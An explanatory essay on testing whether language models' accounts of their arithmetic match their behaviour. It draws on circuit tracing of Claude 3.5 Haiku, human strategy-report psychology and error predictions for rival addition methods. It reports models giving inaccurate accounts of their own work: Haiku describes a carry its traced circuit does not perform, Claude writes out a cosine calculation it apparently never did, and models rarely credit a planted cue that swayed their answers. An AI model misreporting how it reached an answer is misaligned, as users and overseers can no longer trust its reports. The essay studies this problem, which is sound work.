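# Checking Language Models' Accounts of Their Arithmetic Against Their Behaviour

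## A model's account of an addition, and why it needs checking

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from a very large body of text. After companies train it further to answer questions, it can add numbers and, if asked, describe how it reached a sum. This description is a self-report, and it usually gives the method that schools teach. Whether such self-reports match what the network did is unsettled. Addition is convenient for studying this because anyone can work out the right answer and every intermediate step of the school method.

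In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). The researchers had access to the network itself, and found that this explanation did not match the activity that had produced the 95.

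In their method, circuit tracing, the researchers train a replacement network to reproduce the original model's internal activity using "features", units that mostly respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then graph which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output, and test such graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. For 36+59, the graph showed two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled only last digits. On it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

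The self-report is partly right, since the model did, in a sense, look up 6+9. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people have memorised the same table of one-digit sums. But the graph contains no carry step. The school method uses the carried 1 to get 95 rather than 85, whereas the traced circuit uses its rough estimate of 92, which rules out 85 as too far away.

Most of the researchers' analysis used a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=", rather than the conversation in which they asked the model how it did the sum. To check that the computation was the same in both, they computed a second graph for the conversation, starting from the 95 in the model's answer, and found the same set of features. They also had evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature becomes active even in text that does not look like arithmetic, for instance when the model completes the year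 in a journal citation where the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9+9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues say a model can describe a carry it did not make because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. People in the training text usually explain addition by carrying, so the model learns to give the same explanation. Its ability to produce 95 directly came from backpropagation, which adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its prediction errors, and nothing in that procedure ties the resulting circuit to the explanations in the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, is more cautious and says only that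 the mismatch "may reflect" this split. The explanation is plausible, but the 36+59 case does not test it. If it is right, the model would describe the school method however it had added the numbers, so even when it really had carried a 1, its account would be true only by coincidence.

The example is one sum in one model, and the tools used to trace it have limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues call the cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates somewhere, but not of how widely it operates. The tracing is decent evidence that the two paths exist. It is weaker evidence that the model did nothing resembling a carry, because the replacement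 network may have failed to reproduce that part of the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) treats the team's results as suggestive rather than definitive on the wider question of which algorithms language models run.

An outsider also can't easily repeat the exchange. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to the model on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Other researchers have traced arithmetic in other models, and a later section discusses their results.

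### Tokens, forward passes and carries

Judging a language model's account of its addition requires knowing a little about how the model works. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For numbers, a token is one digit or a group of up to three, depending on the model. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which read 147 as three tokens, with Llama-3-8B, which reads it as one. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, with any one or two leftover digits at the end. It therefore splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, where a person would write 1,234,567. When two numbers differ in length, the tokenizer's grouping may not line up units with units and thousands with thousands,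 as the person's does.

A forward pass is one run of the network. It takes in all the tokens so far and produces one new token. That token is added to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next one. Lindsey and colleagues say a model works something out "in its head" when it does so within a single pass, without writing anything down.

Column addition, the school method, works in the opposite direction, starting with the units. In each column, the two digits a and b and the incoming carry c, which is 0 in the units column, add up to T = a + b + c. The digit to write is the remainder when T is divided by 10, and the carry to the next column is 1 if T is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Baeumel and colleagues use 147+255 as an example. The units give 7+5=12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4+5+1=10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1+2+1=4, so the answer is 402.

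The digits in the tens column sum to 9, so the column sends a carry only if it receives one. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never sends a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A run of adjacent columns through which a carry travels in this way is called a carry chain. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of masked diffusion models, which can fill in digits in other orders, measures a chain's length by the longest unbroken run of columns whose digits sum to 9. With random digits, a given column sums to 9 one time in ten, so long chains are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. In a long chain, adding 1 to the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. For example, 44444+55555 is 99999, but 44445+55555 is 100000.

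A model that writes its answer one digit at a time has to settle the leading digit in the first forward pass of the answer. This is difficult because that digit may depend on a carry that starts in the units, and the model has not yet written anything about the units. A model with three-digit tokens can write an answer such as 402 in one pass, but that pass has to get all three digits right.

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any steps first, like the 95 above. Written working, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is one whose training leads it to write such working by default. Written working removes the difficulty about order, because the model can write the units column first and then the tens. Each line becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can use a carry that it has already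 written.

### Three kinds of self-report

The model answered 36+59 directly and explained its answer afterwards. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses that such an explanation comes from a separate computation, in which the model runs again with its own answer as part of the input. This later run is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer, and may produce a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone.

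In Eftekharizadeh's own experiment, models rarely mentioned a known cause of their answers. The experiment used multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which a domain expert endorses a wrong option. In three of the four models tested, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the remaining model did so in 6.4 percent. The questions, from a pool of 2,116, were not arithmetic, but the experimenter controlled the cause, unlike in the 36+59 case.

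Working written before an answer is different, because it can be part of the process it describes. Dalton tested this on additions of two, four and six digits with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose makers have released versions from successive stages of training. Dalton gave the model each problem twice, asking once for only the answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. On problems where both replies finished, the final version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written working than without. The two earlier versions showed no reliable gain. Dalton then blocked the network from attending to chosen passages of its own working. In the final version, blocking statements about carries disturbed the later text more than blocking comparable random passages did. This shows that the written carries affected the later text, but not that blocking them made the answers worse.

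Even so, not all written working can be trusted. Anthropic describes a case where Claude wrote out a supposed calculation of the cosine of a large number, but tracing tools showed no sign that it had done any such calculation. Asking a model for written working also changes the task, so a carry in the working is not evidence that the model carries when answering directly.

A model can also predict its own future answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records did not contain. The survey contrasts this with a study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were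 grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model asked to predict its own answer to 36+59 can just add the numbers, so a prediction that matches its answer shows little more than consistency. It is more informative to ask the model for a prediction it can't get by doing the sum, such as which of two long additions it is more likely to get wrong.

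All three kinds of self-report raise two separate questions. One is whether the report matches the process, and the other is whether the model drew on that process to produce the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls these accuracy and grounding, and gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because training taught it to, without inspecting its own structure. To test for grounding, Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, in a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the planted concept about 20 percent of the time. So self-reports are not all invented, though even these models usually failed. Lindsey also holds that conversation alone cannot distinguish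 genuine introspection from a made-up account, and Eftekharizadeh makes a similar point about behavioural evidence in general. Someone who studies a model only from outside should therefore expect to learn much more about the accuracy of its reports than about their grounding.

### Behavioural signatures

The accuracy of a model's account is hard to judge, because a correct sum is almost no evidence of how the model reached it. Column addition, a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit, and a memorised table all give 95 for 36+59. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one problem, because several processes can generate the same behaviour. They recommend that researchers who compare humans, animals and machines look less at success and more at errors, biases and other patterns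 that processes leave behind. A behavioural signature, in this sense, is a pattern in answers, errors, timing or effort that would be expected from one procedure but not from a rival.

A single mistake is rarely enough to show how a model went wrong. If a model answers 85 to 36+59, it may have forgotten the carry, or it may have worked out the last digit correctly and estimated the size of the sum too low. The two explanations predict different errors over many sums. Forgotten carries produce answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry from the units column, whereas poor estimates can be too high or too low, even on sums with no carry.

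People who can inspect a model's internals have less need of such indirect evidence. Anyone with the skill and the computers can do this with freely downloadable models like Olmo-3. Most people can use commercial models only through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. They may not even see the model's full written working. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers see a summary of Claude's reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting can withhold the summary too. These users can still choose the sums, thousands of them if necessary, put carries wherever a test requires them, and record every answer. Psychologists who ask people how they did a sum cannot watch the calculation either, so they check the reports against response times and errors.

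## How psychologists test people's reports of arithmetic strategies

For years psychologists studied children's addition mainly through response times. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) describes a 1972 experiment in which Groen and Parkman timed first graders on sums no larger than 5+4. The smaller of the two numbers best predicted a child's time, and each extra unit in that number added about 410 milliseconds. We would expect this from a child who starts at the larger number and counts up, so that 2+4 becomes "4, 5, 6". Psychologists call this method the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the minimum of the two numbers.

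The result held up well. According to Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, it appeared in Europe and North America, in groups and in individual children, and in both standard and special education. Siegler nevertheless concluded that the min model was wrong as an account of how young children add. The evidence came from a 1987 study in which Siegler timed children in the usual way but also asked them how they had solved the problems. The method has four steps:

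1. Give the child one problem, and record the answer and the time.
2. Ask the child how he or she solved it.
3. Sort the trials into groups by the strategy the child reported.
4. Test, within each group, whether the times and errors are the ones that strategy would produce.

When Siegler pooled all the trials, the straight line from earlier work reappeared, and anyone without the reports would have concluded that the children always used the min strategy. But the children reported using it on only 36 percent of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most children described at least three. On trials where they reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86 percent of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the pooled data. For each of the other reported strategies, it accounted for less than 40 percent. Both figures matter, because if the children had been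 naming strategies at random, sorting the trials by report would have produced groups with much the same pattern of times.

A made-up example shows how pooled times can mislead. Suppose a child takes 2 seconds to recall any answer, and 2 seconds plus 1 second per count when counting up. The child counts on 36 percent of trials and recalls the answer on the rest. The average time then rises in a straight line from 2.36 seconds when the smaller number is 1 to 3.8 seconds when it is 5. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the child counts on every trial, at nearly three counts a second.

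Adults' times rose by only 20 milliseconds per unit, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. They suggested that adults usually recall the answer and count only when recall fails, on about 5 percent of trials. If adults counted at the first graders' speed on those trials, the average increase would be 5 percent of 410 milliseconds, or about 20.

Errors can also help to identify a strategy, though less clearly. In Siegler's example, children who work out 8×4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make a small slip in adding and get 33. But these are also the most common kinds of error among children who recall the product, and among adults under time pressure. Siegler's explanation is that a child who works out a wrong answer starts to associate it with the problem, and may later recall it. An answer of 36 therefore doesn't show that the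 child was adding fours this time.

### Adults, and the effect of the instructions

Most models of adult arithmetic assumed that adults always recall the answers to simple additions. In *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked adults how they had solved each one. When the two numbers were different, the adults reported recall on more than 80 percent of additions with answers up to 10, but on only 47 percent of those with larger answers. LeFevre and colleagues concluded that adults are slower on additions with larger answers mainly because they more often use a procedure other than recall.

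Uittenhove and colleagues later found a similar split among 90 students in Geneva, who reported recall on 80 percent of small additions and 24 percent of large ones. On the large sums, the times they took also fitted the procedures they described. Most of those who did not report recall said they had split a number to pass through ten, solving 9+3 as 9+1+2, for instance. This is easiest when the larger number is near ten and the smaller one is small, and the difference between the two numbers was the best predictor of these times (a correlation of −0.78). When students reported counting, the best predictor was the smaller number (0.74), as it was for children using the min strategy.

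Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling Stories*, found that they could make adults report more or less use of procedures other than recall by changing the wording of the instructions. They argued that even fairly neutral instructions might lead people to report a variety of strategies. In a typical study, the experimenter explains recall, counting and splitting with examples before asking people to choose among them, and people may think they are supposed to use all of them.

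Instructions could have this effect by changing only what people say, or by changing how people add. In the second case, the reports might be accurate but would describe behaviour that the experimenter had caused. To guard against this, Uittenhove and colleagues first timed the students on six blocks of problems with no reports, then collected the reports in an extra block in a later session. This kept reporting from affecting the times, but the reports and times came from different trials, so the researchers could match them only by person and problem. A student who recalled the answer to 4+3 when reporting may have found it by counting when timed the week before.

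Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, tested how instructions affected 64 adults doing one-digit multiplication. All of them worked under instructions to be fast and under instructions to be accurate, and half also reported how they had solved the problems. The instructions most affected people with relatively low arithmetic fluency. This suggests that Kirk and Ashcraft's objection applies more to studies of less fluent people than to studies of more fluent ones, though it doesn't show that the more fluent people's reports are true.

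Familiarity may also affect what people report. In a doctoral thesis, Metcalfe (2010) trained people on sums such as three+four and six+nine, then tested them on new combinations of the same numbers, such as four+six. They reported more recall on the new sums, although they had not practised them. Metcalfe took this to mean that how familiar a problem looks affects which strategy people choose. People may instead say "I remembered it" when a problem feels familiar, however they solved it, and reports alone can't show which explanation is right.

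### Veridicality and reactivity

Psychologists test whether a report is accurate (veridicality) and whether asking for it changes the process it describes (reactivity). A report can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if someone switches to counting because an experimenter has asked for a report, and then says "I counted", the report is accurate, but the request changed how they solved the problem.

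The general debate about such reports goes back to 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgments, and that their explanations contain mental events that did not happen. Ericsson and Simon (1980, 1984) replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how and when a researcher asks for it. On their theory, people can reliably say aloud what is passing through short-term memory if it is already in words and they don't try to explain it. Ericsson and Simon distrusted reports given afterwards, because people forget and fill in the gaps. They also expected little from reports of automatic processes, which leave little or no trace in short-term memory.

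Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory in an experiment. Twenty-four students did four kinds of task, including adding three three-digit numbers in their heads. They worked silently in one condition, thought aloud in another, and in others worked silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the additions by 14 percentage points but raised it by 20 points on a task in which students chose the better of two gambles.

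Ericsson and Simon's theory would allow for the first result, since the additions put a heavy load on short-term memory, but it did not predict the second. Thinking aloud did not significantly affect a task with visual patterns, where the theory gave more reason to expect an effect. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for reactivity each time by comparing people who report with people who work in silence. Only six students did each task in each of the main conditions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the advice doesn't depend on them.

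Performance also changed in some of the conditions where students reported afterwards, even though they had solved the problems in silence. The students knew they would have to report, and Russo and colleagues suggest that people in this position may try to memorise a few steps so they have something to say, which takes effort away from the sum.

The same experiment gives some evidence on veridicality. Students who thought aloud during an addition mentioned 3.6 early steps of the calculation on average. Those who reported afterwards with only their answer in view mentioned 0.6, which suggests that they had forgotten most of the steps. Those who reported afterwards with the original problem in view mentioned 5.2. It's unlikely that they remembered more steps than other students noticed at the time. As Russo and colleagues argue, some of them probably looked at the problem and worked out what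 they must have done. The comparison is imperfect because the students who thought aloud may have left steps out, and there is no complete record of anyone's thoughts to check against. Still, it is a reason for caution about reports of arithmetic in particular, because anyone who knows the school method can reconstruct the steps from the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had the problem in view when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

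Reports about simple problems seem to be more accurate. Jolles (2015), in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, asked 106 Dutch children how they had solved simple multiplications, and found that the reports largely fitted known patterns of response times, accuracy and errors. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008) compared 59 second and third graders' reports of how they solved simple additions with an observer's judgment of the strategy. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.948 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). However, an observer can see children counting on their fingers or moving their lips, but has much less evidence when a child works silently.

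These results probably differ from those of Russo and colleagues partly because the children had less to remember. The students in Russo's study took about 15 seconds on each addition and had to recount the intermediate steps. A child who has just solved 3+6 only needs to say whether they counted or remembered the answer.

### When behaviour contradicts the report

Even a simple report can be wrong. Siegler and Eric Jenkins wanted to see when children first used the min strategy, which is to count up from the larger number. They gave four- and five-year-olds seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions, videotaped them, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy during the study, and some of them knew they were doing something new. Others said they had counted from one, although they had audibly started at the larger number.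 These children seem to have described their usual method instead of the one they had just used.

Siegler and Stern (1998) used response times to show that children often use a strategy before they report it. They gave second graders problems of the form a + b − b, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel and answer 18. The shortcut is much faster, so a sharp drop in response time shows that a child has probably started to use it. For almost 90 percent of the children, this drop came before they reported the shortcut. Among children who got such problems on every trial, 80 percent reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. They evidently had the words to describe it, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the delay. This is the best human case of behaviour correcting a report, because the two procedures take very different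 amounts of time and the children's later reports confirmed what their response times had suggested.

Uittenhove and colleagues think that educated adults make a comparable mistake throughout their lives. From 90 students, they selected 51 who reported recalling the answer to almost every addition with a sum up to 10. These students took 720 milliseconds on 2+1 and 918 on 4+3, although one might expect the times to be about equal if they were recalling both answers. For sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, their times rose by about 45 milliseconds for each unit added to either number. The other small sums showed little or no such increase. The increase was 70 milliseconds per unit for students with less working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) and 29 for those with more, as one would expect from a process with several steps.

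Uittenhove and colleagues propose that these adults run through the number sequence automatically, taking three steps and then two more for 3+2. The process would be so fast that people are aware only of its result and think they remembered it. The limit at 4 would reflect how many items a person can hold in attention at once. If this is right, the students' reports of recall on these sums are sincere but mistaken.

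Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the same times and defended the view that the students recalled the answers. If the students were counting out both numbers, 1+4 should take as long as 2+3, since both need five steps, but 1+4 was 48 milliseconds faster. They also found no break at 4. When they left out sums involving 1, the times kept rising in a nearly straight line up to a total of 8. They add that children normally give up counting out both numbers in favour of the min strategy, so it would be odd for the more primitive method to become automatic. They propose instead that recall takes longer when similar problems and their answers compete in memory. An existing model of such interference predicted the times on the very small sums with high precision.

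In their reply, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) objected that Chen and Campbell got their straight line by leaving out totals of 9 and 10. They also argued that the interference model predicts a similar rise on the remaining small sums, where the measured times were flat. Their complaint about the omission is fair, especially because the line runs through only a handful of averages. But they do not explain why 1+4 was faster than 2+3.

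Later work has not settled the matter. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, holds that the evidence for recall is not clear-cut. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that a region in the parietal lobe becomes more responsive with age to the size of very small sums, and takes this as a sign that counting has become automatic. Andras and Macizo (2025) favour recall. In *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, they tested 61 first and sixth graders on one-digit additions. Both grades took longer as the numbers got larger when the two numbers differed. Andras and Macizo consider this inconsistent with the automatic-counting theory, which assigns different processes to the very small sums and the other small ones.

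Whether the students' times contradict their reports depends on how long recall should take. If it takes equally long for every sum, the times are strong evidence against the reports, but if competing memories slow it by different amounts for different sums, the times may be compatible with the reports. Neither theory fits all the data, so it has not been established that the students misreported how they add. Siegler and Stern had an easier task, because nobody disputes that cancelling two numbers is quicker than adding one and then subtracting it.

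### Telling people which method to use

Comparing strategies as people freely use them has another weakness, because people choose different strategies for different problems. Siegler found that young children use the min strategy more often on 9+1, where it takes one count, and count from one more often on 5+5, where the min strategy would still take five. If a researcher compares the average time on all min trials with the average on all trials where children counted from one, the min average will be lower partly because those trials include more of the easier problems, like 9+1.

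*Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews a method psychologists use to study strategies. In the choice condition, people solve problems however they like. In the no-choice conditions, the experimenter tells them to use one strategy on every problem. Since everyone then uses each strategy on the same problems, the researcher can measure its speed and accuracy without the results depending on which problems people choose to use it on.

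Researchers can also use the method to test reports. When people are required to count, their response times show how long counting takes them on each problem. Researchers can then check whether the same people take similar times on trials where they chose their strategy freely and said they counted. This is better than relying on a theory of how long counting ought to take. It would not have settled the dispute about very small sums, though, because nobody can follow an instruction to count unconsciously.

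Imposing a procedure is useful only if people follow it. Russo and colleagues told their students to add the columns from right to left without going back, and tracked their eye movements to check. They rarely had to warn anyone. Silent one-digit sums give researchers less to track, and a person told to solve 3+4 by counting may already know the answer. A person told to recall an answer can't do so without having learned it. The two conditions also differ in a way unrelated to the strategies themselves, because people who choose freely may switch strategies from one problem to the next, and switching may take time.

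A researcher can get some of the same benefit without telling people which strategy to use, by choosing problems on which one strategy takes far fewer steps than another. Siegler and Jenkins gave children sums such as 24+3 and 2+23. For 24+3, counting to the answer from one takes 27 counts, while the min strategy takes three. Within two sessions, the children's use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which they counted, and it stayed high when easier sums returned.

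### What the method assumes

Sorting trials by report and checking them against behaviour works only under certain assumptions:

1. More steps take more time. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* (2024) applies this directly to data from 200 children of about twelve, using the number of counts in the min strategy to estimate how long each count takes. The assumption fails if steps run side by side, as the two paths did in the traced circuit for 36+59. Times can also mislead if a single step, such as recall, takes longer on some problems than on others. For language models there is the further difficulty of finding a substitute for response time, such as the number of tokens written.

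2. The report and the performance draw on a shared memory of the episode. A child who has just counted "6, 7, 8, 9" can usually remember doing so. Without such a memory, a report that fits the behaviour may be no more than a good guess about how people solve that kind of problem. A model that explains a direct answer afterwards may be in this position.

3. Strategies vary from trial to trial, and the researcher can sort them. The variety may be large: Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34+68. But there must be some variety in the reports for Siegler's comparison to work. If a model describes the school method after every sum, all the trials fall into one group, and the researcher can only ask whether that group's errors fit the school method better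 than they fit a rival.

4. Reporting changes little. With people this calls for a comparison group that works in silence, and even a report given afterwards can affect the performance of someone who expects to give it. A researcher who studies a language model can record its direct answer in a conversation that contains no mention of method, and put the question about method only after that answer is fixed.

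## What each way of adding predicts

To test a model that always reports using column addition, the method taught in school, a researcher has to work out which sums each possible method would get wrong and what the wrong answers would be. There are at least three other methods: combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, one-digit lookahead, and recall of stored sums. The predictions below are deduced from how each method works, except where a named study measured something.

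### Making the report specific

The account "I added the ones and carried the 1" is too vague to test, partly because it doesn't specify the order of the columns. Someone who adds 30+50=80, then 6+9=15, and then goes back to change the 8 to a 9 could truthfully say they carried the 1. But they would work out the left-hand digits before knowing the carries, and their typical mistake would be forgetting to go back.

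The report also leaves out where the model holds the carry. A direct answer includes no written working, so the network has to keep the carry in its internal activity. If it passes a carry from column to column within one forward pass, each column uses up some of a fixed number of processing layers. We would then expect more errors on sums with long carry chains than on sums with the same number of carries in short chains.

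Finally, the report doesn't include how the method fails when a sum is too hard for it. A model that adds in columns might drop a carry, carry when it shouldn't, get a one-digit sum wrong or misalign the numbers, and each mistake produces different wrong answers.

The word "carried" can refer to an extra step that a sum either needs or doesn't, or to difficulty that grows with the sum of the units digits. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, analysed the times of 16 men choosing between two answers to additions such as 27+48. Sums with a carry took longer, but the times rose by about 44 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum of the units digits, with or without a carry. Once the researchers had allowed for this rise, whether a sum needed a carry explained no significant further variation in the times. On this pattern, 17+39 is harder than 24+37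 because its units digits add up to 16 rather than 11, although both sums need one carry.

A gradual rise in difficulty as the units sum grows is only weak evidence against a separate carrying step, because large units sums are also the ones that carry. Klein and colleagues think the size of the units sum and carrying both play a part. So a gradual rise in a model's difficulty does not alone refute its report that it carries.

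The predictions below use the simplest version of column addition, which works from right to left, gets every one-digit sum right, and has the same chance of losing each carry.

### The rivals

The circuit that Anthropic's researchers traced for 36+59 combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. This amounts to taking the numbers that have the right last digit and choosing the one nearest the estimate. The answer is right whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, and otherwise it is off by a multiple of ten. A rough estimate can easily be that close when adding two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers it would have to be within 5 of a total in the billions, and would no longer be rough. We would therefore expect a long answer to have the right first digits and last digit but the wrong middle digits.

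A real model may combine more than two clues. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in Llama3-8B, in which many neurons each respond to a simple property of a problem and add support for certain answers. On average, more of these neurons responded to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support in total. If some of that missing support concerns the last digit, the last digit can be wrong too, so the errors may be less regular than the two-clue version predicts.

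In one-digit lookahead, a model writes the sum from left to right and checks only the next column for a carry. Baeumel and colleagues, who proposed it to explain the errors of several open models, give an exact rule. For each digit of the answer, add the two digits in the column to its right:

- If they make 8 or less, there is no carry.
- If they make 10 or more, carry 1.
- If they make 9, the carry depends on columns further right, which the rule ignores, so choose 0 or 1 at random.

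Recall requires the model to have stored the sum. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which a large network could plausibly store, and 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. There are about 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so recall of whole sums can't explain success on random additions of that length. If the model recalls short sums, we would expect difficulty to depend on how often a sum appears in the training text, and wrong answers to be the answers to similar sums.

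| Procedure | Likely errors | Effect of length | Effect of carries | Hardest digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | Too low by 10, 100 and so on, where a carry is lost | Gradual fall in accuracy, because there are more carries to lose | Errors only on sums with carries, and more errors with more carries | Any digit that should receive a carry |
| Rough estimate with exact last digit | Too high or too low by a multiple of ten | Steep fall once estimates miss by more than 5 | None, if estimates are equally good with and without carries | The tens digit in short sums, the middle digits in long ones |
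| One-digit lookahead | One digit too high or too low by 1 | Gradual fall, because there are more columns to guess at | None from most carries; errors where a column's digits add to 9, with or without a carry | The digit to the left of such a column |
| Recall of stored sums | Answers to similar sums | Failure once there are too many sums to store | None, unless sums with carries are rarer in the training text | None in particular |

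Every procedure except recall should produce the correct last digit. If a model nearly always gets that digit right, this is evidence against pure recall but not evidence for carrying.

### 36+59

An answer of 85 could come from a lost carry, which leaves 3+5=8 for the tens, or from any estimate between 80 and 90, since 85 is then the nearest number ending in 5. It could also come from recall, since 85 is the correct answer to 36+49.

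An answer of 105 is more informative. An estimate between 100 and 110 would produce it, but a lost carry would not, because it can only make the answer too low. Column addition could give 105 only through another mistake, such as taking 3+5+1 to be 10. One-digit lookahead predicts no error on this sum, because 6+9 is well over 10.

A researcher who tried only this sum might never see 105, even from a model that was estimating. The estimate in the traced circuit was near 92. The nearest candidate becomes 85 if the estimate falls below 90, and 105 if it rises above 100. If the model's estimates scatter evenly around 92, most of its errors will be 85. So the test needs many sums, including some where the estimate is likely to be high.

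Sums without a carry provide another check. The sum 32+47=79 has no carry to lose, so an answer of 69 counts against a lost carry and fits a poor estimate. An answer of 89 also rules out a lost carry, but the model could have added a carry by mistake because the units digits add to 9. Bie and colleagues call this a close-carry error, in which a digit is wrong by one because the model carried at a column total of 9 or failed to carry at a total of 10. A sum like 32+44=76 avoids this ambiguity because its units digits add to only 6, so answers of 66 and 86 would both be hard to explain as carrying errors.

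### 147+255 and 157+255

Longer sums can distinguish column addition from lookahead. Both 147+255=402 and 157+255=412 have two carries, one from the units and one from the tens, so they should be about equally hard for a model that uses plain column addition.

With one-digit lookahead, the model can fail only on 147+255. To write the first digit, it adds 1+2=3 and checks the tens, where 4+5=9. Whether the tens carry depends on the units, which it hasn't checked yet, so it has to guess. If it guesses that there is no carry, it writes 3. For the next digit it checks the units, finds 7+5=12, and correctly writes 0, then 2. The answer is therefore 302 half the time and 402 the other half. In 157+255 the tens digits add to 10, so there must be a carry, and the answer is 412 every time.

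A single answer of 302 proves little, because a model that adds in columns and loses the carry from the tens would also give it. A model that uses lookahead may also give a different wrong answer. Baeumel and colleagues note that for sums like 246+155=401, models often answered 391 instead of the 301 that strict lookahead gives. They suggest that after wrongly writing 3, a model produces later digits that bring the answer closer to the true total. By the same reasoning, 147+255 would give 392. A pupil who forgets the carry from the units gets the same answer, so an error that looks like a slip in the school method may have come from lookahead. Comparing error rates on many sums like 147+255 with those on many like 157+255 gives better evidence.

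If 147+255 turns out to be harder, that would be evidence against plain column addition, but lookahead is not the only alternative. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model estimates the carry into each digit as a continuous quantity. The paper defines the carry potential as the sum of the columns to the right, written as decimals. For the first digit of 147+255, the tens contribute 9/10 and the units 12/100, which makes 1.02. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the model's estimate contains random error, it will sometimes fall below 1, and the model will miss the carry. For 157+255 the potential is 1.12, so a miss is much less likely.

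Other sums can distinguish this account from lookahead. The table below gives the chance of a wrong first digit under each. The figures for the estimate are based on a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.05, which Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B's errors on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The noise level may differ for shorter sums, so the ranking matters more than the exact percentages.

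| Sum | Carries | One-digit lookahead | Carry potential | Noisy estimate of the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147+255=402 | 2 | 50% | 1.02 | 34% |
| 157+255=412 | 2 | 0% | 1.12 | 1% |
| 139+259=398 | 1 | 0% | 0.98 | 34% |
| 141+251=392 | 0 | 50% | 0.92 | 5% |

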